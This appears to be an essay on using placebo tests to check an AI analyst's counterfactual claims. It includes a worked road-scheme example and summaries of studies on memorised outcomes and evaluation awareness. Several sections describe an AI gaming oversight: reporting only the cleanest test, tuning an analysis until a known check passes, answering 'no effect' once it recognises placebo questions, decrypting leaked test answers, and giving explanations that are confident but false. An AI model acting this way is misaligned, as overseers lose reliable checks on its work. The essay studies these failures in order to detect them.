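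Some of this shortfall may have arisen without anyone hiding a test, because economists may abandon studies that fail a placebo test and journals may reject them. Placebo tests are meant to screen out biased studies. However, the 5% benchmark already assumes that every biased study has been removed, so the shortfall must include sound studies that failed by chance or tests that somebody left out. At least 98.9% of the papers concluded that their placebo tests supported the design.

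If one failed test can keep a good paper from being published, researchers with sound studies have a reason to leave tests out. With eight independent tests at the 5% level, a sound design fails at least one 34% of the time. Snyder and Zhuo (2018), in *Sniff Tests as a Screen in the Publication Process*, collected nearly 30,000 published placebo, balance and similar tests from economics journals. They call them "sniff tests" because rejecting the null is bad news for the author and the standards for passing are informal. Their subtitle, *Throwing out the Wheat with the Chaff*, refers to the risk of screening out good papers along with bad ones.

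### Picking the best of several tests

An AI analyst can run a placebo test in seconds, so it can try many and show the overseer one. Suppose a design is biased and each available placebo test has a 50% chance of detecting the bias. A single test chosen in advance lets the design through half of the time. If the analyst runs k independent tests and reports whichever looks cleanest, the design fails only when all k of them detect the bias:

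chance that a biased design passes = 1 − powerᵏ

The table also shows the probability an overseer should give to the design being sound after a pass, if the overseer started at even odds and knows how many tests the analyst ran.

| Tests run, best one reported | Biased design passes, 50% power | Belief that the design is sound | Biased design passes, 90% power | Belief that the design is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
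| 1 | 50% | 66% | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 88% | 53% | 27% | 79% |
| 5 | 97% | 51% | 41% | 71% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 50% | 57% | 64% |

If an analyst runs five tests at 50% power and reports only one that passed, that pass is almost no evidence. An overseer who assumes it was the only test would still put the probability at 66%. Running several tests inflates the pass rate less when the tests are related, because they tend to fail together.

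The same eight tests are useful if the overseer sees every result. Requiring all eight to pass would reject a third of sound designs, so the overseer might decide in advance to allow one failure. If the tests are independent, a sound design would then pass 94% of the time. A biased design would pass only 3.5% of the time if each test has 50% power, and a pass would raise the overseer's belief that the design is sound from 50% to 96%. The tests and their power are the same as in the last row of the table, and only who decides which results count has changed.

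### Who chooses the tests, and when

An analyst can also keep the test the same and change the analysis. If it knows that the overseer will check for an effect on last year's sales, it can add and drop controls until that effect is no longer significant. With five sufficiently different versions of a biased analysis, the chance that at least one passes is again as high as 97%. The agent could do this without intending to deceive anyone, just by following an instruction to "make sure the placebo test passes", and its work would look diligent. As with pre-trend tests, the version that passes may even be more biased than the versions that failed.

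The overseer should choose the placebo tests, keep them from the agent, and run them only after the agent has submitted its final analysis, so that the agent cannot tune the analysis to those tests. This is practical with coding agents because they submit executable code. The overseer can freeze the code, replace the outcome or the treatment with a placebo, and run it without involving the agent again. A fixed procedure, such as the notebook that Netflix's agent runs, leaves less room for tuning, but the same precautions are needed if the agent can still choose the controls.

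Hall describes a workflow that makes part of this separation. Yiqing Xu and Leo Yang built it to replicate published studies. Researchers, rather than the agent, choose which checks to run and specify them in fixed templates. The agent then obtains each study's data and code and runs those checks across dozens of papers.

If an agent fails a placebo test and revises its analysis after seeing the result, passing the same test the second time is much weaker evidence that the analysis is sound. As with the locked batches, a result used to revise an analysis cannot also be used to evaluate the revision. An overseer who expects revisions should hold some placebo outcomes in reserve and use new ones for each test.

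Running an AI analyst's final code, unchanged, on a placebo outcome can reveal confounding in the chosen analysis, but not that the agent picked that analysis over fifty others because its result was significant. To detect this kind of selection, the overseer has to rerun the whole agent, either on new data with no effect or on subsamples, and see what it chooses to report.

Even if the overseer chooses the tests, the choice may be unfair. An overseer who dislikes an estimate could pick a placebo outcome that the treatment does affect, or one with its own biases, as in the test that sound models of teachers' effects failed. The overseer should therefore also write down the tests, and how many failures to allow, before seeing the estimate.

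## Building placebo tests for an AI's counterfactual answer: a worked example

In this invented example, a town narrows its main roads and adds crossings, and the council later asks an AI analyst what the scheme achieved. The AI answers that the scheme cut road injuries by 12%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. That gives a z-score of −12/4 = −3.0. If the scheme had done nothing, a z-score at least that far from zero would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

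### Forty towns without a scheme

The overseer picks 40 towns that had no scheme, gives each a made-up starting date and asks the AI the same question about each. The right answer is always zero. The AI's answers average −3% and vary more than sampling error can explain, with an extra standard deviation of 5 points.

The overseer can then calibrate the result as drug safety researchers do, by subtracting the average error and adding the extra spread to the sampling error:

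z = (−12 + 3) / √(5² + 4²) = −9 / 6.4 ≈ −1.4

The p-value rises from 0.003 to 0.16, and the 95% interval now runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 4%. With errors like these, about three of the 40 towns would appear to have cut injuries by 12% or more without doing anything. The scheme may still have worked, since the best estimate is a 9% fall, but the evidence is much weaker than the AI's answer suggested. More data from the town would not help much, because even with no sampling error the score would be −9/5 = −1.8.

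The result also depends on which towns the overseer picks. Councils often act after a bad year for accidents, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year whatever the council does. If the starting dates for the forty towns are arbitrary, most won't come just after a bad year, so the overseer should look for towns and dates where injuries had just spiked in a similar way. If the AI's answers for those averaged −8% with the same spread, the score would shrink to −4/6.4, or about −0.6.

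### Dates, unaffected outcomes and injected effects

The results from the 40 towns show how far off the AI's answers usually are, but we need other tests to check for a problem specific to this town.

| Test | Right answer | Would catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretend this town's scheme began two years early | Zero | A decline that was already under way | Anything that began at the same time as the scheme |
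| Replace road injuries with injuries at home | Zero | A change in how the local hospital admits or records patients | Anything that affects only roads, such as dearer petrol |
| Delete 10% of the later injuries in the placebo towns | About 10 points below the earlier answers | A method that shrinks effects or always finds none | Confounding, which the deletions leave as it was |

For the early date, the AI should receive only data from before the real scheme began. A test at a single date is weak. With a standard error of 4 points, it has an 85% chance of detecting a bias of 12 points, which is as large as the whole estimate, but only about a 32% chance of detecting a bias of 6 points.

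Injuries on a nearby motorway would be a better check for the effect of higher petrol prices than injuries at home. But drivers avoiding the narrowed roads may switch to the motorway, so the scheme could affect injuries there.

If the AI's answers fell by only 6 points after the overseer deleted 10% of the injuries, the method would recover only 60% of a real effect. The corrected estimate for the town would then be a 15% fall (−9/0.6), with an interval from a 36% fall to a 6% rise. As with the simulated cases in drug safety studies, the overseer should mostly delete injuries of the kind the scheme would prevent, such as those to pedestrians on main roads, rather than choose at random.

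### The same procedure for every town

A placebo test evaluates a procedure, so the 40 answers are informative about the forty-first only if the AI produced all 41 in the same way. When the AI's answer comes from code, the overseer can easily ensure this by running the code unchanged on each town's data.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) applies the logic of placebo tests to fixed algorithms of this kind. The test checks whether an algorithm predicts what it should, such as success at university, better than something it should not, such as an applicant's race. In an admissions example, the test showed that the algorithm predicted success better than it predicted gender, but did not show the same for race. The comparison is fair because the researcher tests the same algorithm against each outcome.

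A direct verbal answer may not meet the condition. A model may repeat a published evaluation when asked about a well-known scheme, but there is no evaluation to repeat for a town that never had one, so the model may answer with what such schemes usually achieve. Errors in its answers about such towns would reveal little about its answers on well-known schemes, even though the questions look identical.

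*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models use different routes. Li and colleagues tested nine models on about 470 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Prompting the models to reason step by step improved their forecasts for events after their training data ended, but worsened them for earlier events. Li and colleagues suggest that, without the reasoning, the models were retrieving memorised outcomes for the earlier events, though they inferred this from the scores and did not observe it directly.

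The placebo question also has to contain the false premise that the town had a scheme. A model that replies "I have no record of one" is right, but the overseer learns nothing about its errors. If the overseer instead admits that there was no scheme, any model can answer zero. A verbal answer also has no sampling error to put into the calibration, and asking again only measures how consistent the model is.

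The simplest solution is to have the AI write code and treat only the code's output as its answer. If the analysis needs judgement, such as choosing comparison towns by hand, the overseer can treat the whole agent as the procedure. The overseer then runs the agent in a separate session for each town, with the same instructions and tools, so that the spread of its answers includes the effect of its choices. If nobody can turn a verbal answer into code or a repeatable agent run, placebo tests on other questions should not count in its favour.

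### When the model has memorised the outcome

Suppose the AI predicts injuries directly instead of writing code, and the overseer asks how many injuries a town would have had last year without a scheme. The answer for a placebo town is the recorded number, which may have been in the model's training data, whereas no record exists of the answer for the town with the scheme.

| | Recorded injuries | True number without a scheme | Model's answer, no recall | Model's answer, with recall |
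|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo town | 100 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Town with the scheme | 88 | 92 | 100 | 100 |

Recall removes the error in the placebo town but not in the town with the scheme, where the model's answer implies that the scheme prevented 12 injuries when it prevented four. If recall reduced the average error across the 40 towns to zero and the extra spread to 1 point, the calibrated score would be −2.9, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that the original estimate needed almost no correction.

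Pre-period fit is also uninformative, because the model may be recalling data from the years before the scheme. However, a close fit does not prove recall. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that low error often means only that a series is smooth or that the model generalises well.

Finance researchers have developed tests for recall, because a model that "predicts" old share prices may simply have read about them. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date. They asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, and allowed the answer "unknown". Their measure of recall is the probability the model gives to the two definite answers:

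recall = P(up) + P(down)

In July 2020, Kodak's shares soared after the company announced a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. Without seeing any news, the model gave a probability of about 99.99% that the shares would rise the following day. Recall was at least 95% on about 23% of the company-days from 2012 to 2023. The model's training data ends in December 2023, and recall stayed below 0.01% on all 7,806 queries about 2024.

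A model may have memorised an outcome without using it in a forecast. Gao and colleagues therefore also had the model classify real headlines as good or bad for the share price, and fitted a regression:

next day's return = b₁ × forecast + b₂ × recall + b₃ × (forecast × recall)

If b₃ is positive, the forecasts are more strongly related to returns where the model recalls more, which suggests that the forecasts rely partly on memory. On average, a forecast one step more favorable went with a 0.21% higher return. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall raised that difference by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third. The researchers found a similar but smaller effect when the model used transcripts of company earnings calls to forecast investment.

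They treated 2024 as a placebo period and found no significant b₃. This is weaker support than it seems, because estimating b₃ requires recall to vary, and recall was close to zero all year. A positive b₃ might also arise without a leak if headlines on memorable days move prices more. The sudden drop in recall when the training data ends is better evidence that the measure captures memorised outcomes.

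A model's claim not to know something is unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5 denies knowing an outcome but produces the correct value. In the traffic case, the overseer should therefore ask the AI for each town's injury figures and insist on a guess. If the AI's placebo errors are smaller in towns where its guesses are more accurate, recall is a likely reason. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) similarly builds a portfolio from a model's recollections of currency returns and uses it as a benchmark for the model's forecasts.

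Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work well. When Li and colleagues told their models to use only knowledge from before 2023, the instruction closed just 48% of the gap in accuracy between events the models could have read about and events they could not. That share ranged from 33% for politics questions to 91% for business questions. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem, because over 98% of the reasoning the researchers checked contained no reference to anything after the cutoff.

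Questions about later events might be harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data runs to about the end of that quarter, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ends in September, scored 0.204. The two models scored similarly on questions from after both their cutoffs.

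That difference may not all come from memorised answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) separates leakage from recency, the legitimate advantage of having read more about the period just before an event. DeepSeek-V3.2 had both advantages for events in late 2024.

An agent that can search the web has another way to find the outcome. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested search services that are supposed to return only pages from before a given date, and all of them leaked outcomes. With results from two of these services, Google's Gemini had Brier scores of 0.137 and 0.080, far better than any model or even the prediction market scored on live questions.

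### Removing the benefit of recall

Disguising the data is a good remedy in the traffic case. The overseer can remove the towns' names, relabel the years and change the figures, as Chou and colleagues did with the job-training data. Gao and colleagues warn that masking names can leave subtler cues, and a headline about a drug loan would still point to Kodak. But a column of monthly injury counts has few such cues, and the analysis does not need the town's name. The disguise also prevents the AI from using legitimate local knowledge, such as a factory closure.

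The overseer can also test the model on events from after its training, but *OracleProto* (2026) notes that a published cutoff date does not guarantee that the model knows nothing later. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindcast* that such events also become unusable as newer models train on more recent data. Their tests replay old prediction markets and let the model read only Reddit posts from before a chosen date, which prevents leaks through search. The researchers can keep ahead of the training data by adding new markets as models improve.

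Another approach is to train a model only on text from before a given date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a set of such models, one for each cutoff year, and checks that they predict text from after the cutoff less accurately. It also reports that knowledge of later events raised the Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of one model's trading signals from 3.20 to 3.65. However, an overseer is unlikely to train a new model for each question, and the AI that a council uses will be a different one.

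Fixed code avoids most of the problem, because a regression uses only the data it is given. The AI could still use its memory when it writes the code, for instance by choosing comparison towns that it knows had a good year. It cannot tailor the code to 40 placebo towns in this way if it doesn't know which towns the overseer will use.

### When the model recognises a placebo question

A question about a road scheme that no newspaper ever mentioned may look like a test to the AI. If the AI recognises all 40 placebo questions and answers "no effect" without analysing anything, the overseer will estimate both the average error and the extra spread as zero, and the town's score will go back to −3.0.

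Monitoring may not reveal this. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

What a model thinks a test is for may matter more than whether it suspects a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's objective substantially raised its success rate if the stated objective was correct and substantially lowered it if the objective was wrong. All six models also did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, so evaluations do not always overstate a model's performance.

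A newer model may respond more readily to being told that it is being tested. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tests with a coding task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. When a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The post calls the work very tentative, and these figures cover only one task. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result does not clearly conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

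The overseer aims to hide which towns are placebos. One way is to disguise the real town along with the other 40 and submit all 41 datasets in random order. The AI may well realise that most of them are tests, but it cannot treat the real one differently if it does not know which it is.

The overseer can also improve the test by injecting effects, for example by deleting 10% of the later injuries in half of the placebo towns. "No effect" is then the wrong answer for those 20 towns, so the AI has to analyse the data to do well. But if the AI can still tell which town is real, it might analyse the placebo towns more carefully than the real one.

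The overseer should not publish the test datasets. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, leaked into papers and blog posts, where a model could come across them while searching. In some cases, Opus 4.6 also worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

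### Claims about edited prompts, checked by experiment

When an AI makes a counterfactual claim about how a language model would have responded to a different prompt, researchers can check it directly by changing the prompt and running the model again. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) used this method to build a large set of claims with known answers, including many where the right answer is "almost no effect".

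An AI investigator looked for odd behaviour by other models and tried edits that might explain it. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

Each claim is that a given edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit moved the rate by 50 points or more, counted it as false if the edit moved the rate by 15 or less, and left out everything in between. The false claims work as placebo questions. They are not obviously false, because the investigator had thought each edit worth trying.

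The researchers showed Gemma's conversations to three other models and asked how likely each claim was to be true. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 |

Opus 4.8 was right about 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones. Giving the predictors tools for reading Gemma's internal activity did not improve their scores.

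These models can tell edits that matter from edits that don't, but not reliably enough to replace the experiment. The study also makes the task easier than it might be in practice by leaving out intermediate effects and making about half of the claims true. If only one edit in ten mattered and the error rates stayed the same, a "yes" from Opus 4.8 would be right about 24% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues also asked models about their own behaviour. In one test, a user describes a dispute and gives an opinion about who is to blame, and the model agrees. The researchers then ask the model whether it would have answered differently without that opinion.

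| Model answering | "Yes" when the opinion had changed the answer | "Yes" when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on such claims | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained on such claims | 11% | 0% |

The untrained Qwen3.5-397B passes every placebo question because it always answers no, while the untrained Qwen3-8B always answers yes and so would pass any test of only real effects.

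Models do not seem to have special insight into themselves, either. When the researchers trained two models on the same data about one of them, that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did. An overseer therefore has little reason to trust an AI's account of its own behaviour more than another AI's account of it.

### Training a model on the tests

If developers reward a model for passing placebo tests, it may learn to pass them without becoming more accurate. In the traffic case, suppose they reward answers close to zero for towns without a scheme. The model might learn to adjust better for trends and bad years, which is what the developers want. It might also learn one of two shortcuts:

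| What the model learns | Average placebo error | Extra spread | Answer for the real town | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −3% | 5 | −12% | −1.4 |
| Divide every answer and standard error by four | −0.75% | 1.25 | −3% | −1.4 |
| Answer zero for placebo towns only | 0% | 0 | −12% | −3.0 |

Dividing every answer by four makes the placebo results look much better but leaves the calibrated score unchanged, because the errors and the estimate shrink together. The overseer could detect this by injecting a known effect, since deleting 10% of the injuries would move the answers by only 2.5 points. The second shortcut does more harm, because the real answer is as biased as before and the calibration no longer corrects for it. To detect that shortcut, the overseer needs placebo towns that the model cannot distinguish from real ones.

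Karvonen and colleagues found a similar shortcut when they trained models to write explanations of their behaviour instead of answering yes or no. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost never attributed its verdict on a dispute to the user's opinion. Afterwards it did so in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 82% where it had not. It had learned to give the kind of explanation the training data contained, whether or not it was true. The trained models' explanations also made strong predictors less accurate, because they were confident, specific and often wrong.

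Training on the yes-or-no claims had better results. The trained models improved on both the disputes in the table and the prompts from a separate safety-testing tool, neither of which were in the training data. Training against checkable counterfactuals can therefore teach models something that carries over to new cases. The researchers could tell the two outcomes apart only because they tested the models on material unlike the training data.

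The overseer's placebo tests therefore have to stay out of training, and some should differ in kind from anything the developers use. If the developers train on injury counts for English towns, the overseer might test on hospital admissions in Spain. Keeping the datasets secret is not enough, because developers who try ten versions of a model on the same 40 towns and release the one with the smallest errors are selecting for performance on those towns, even if no version trained on them.
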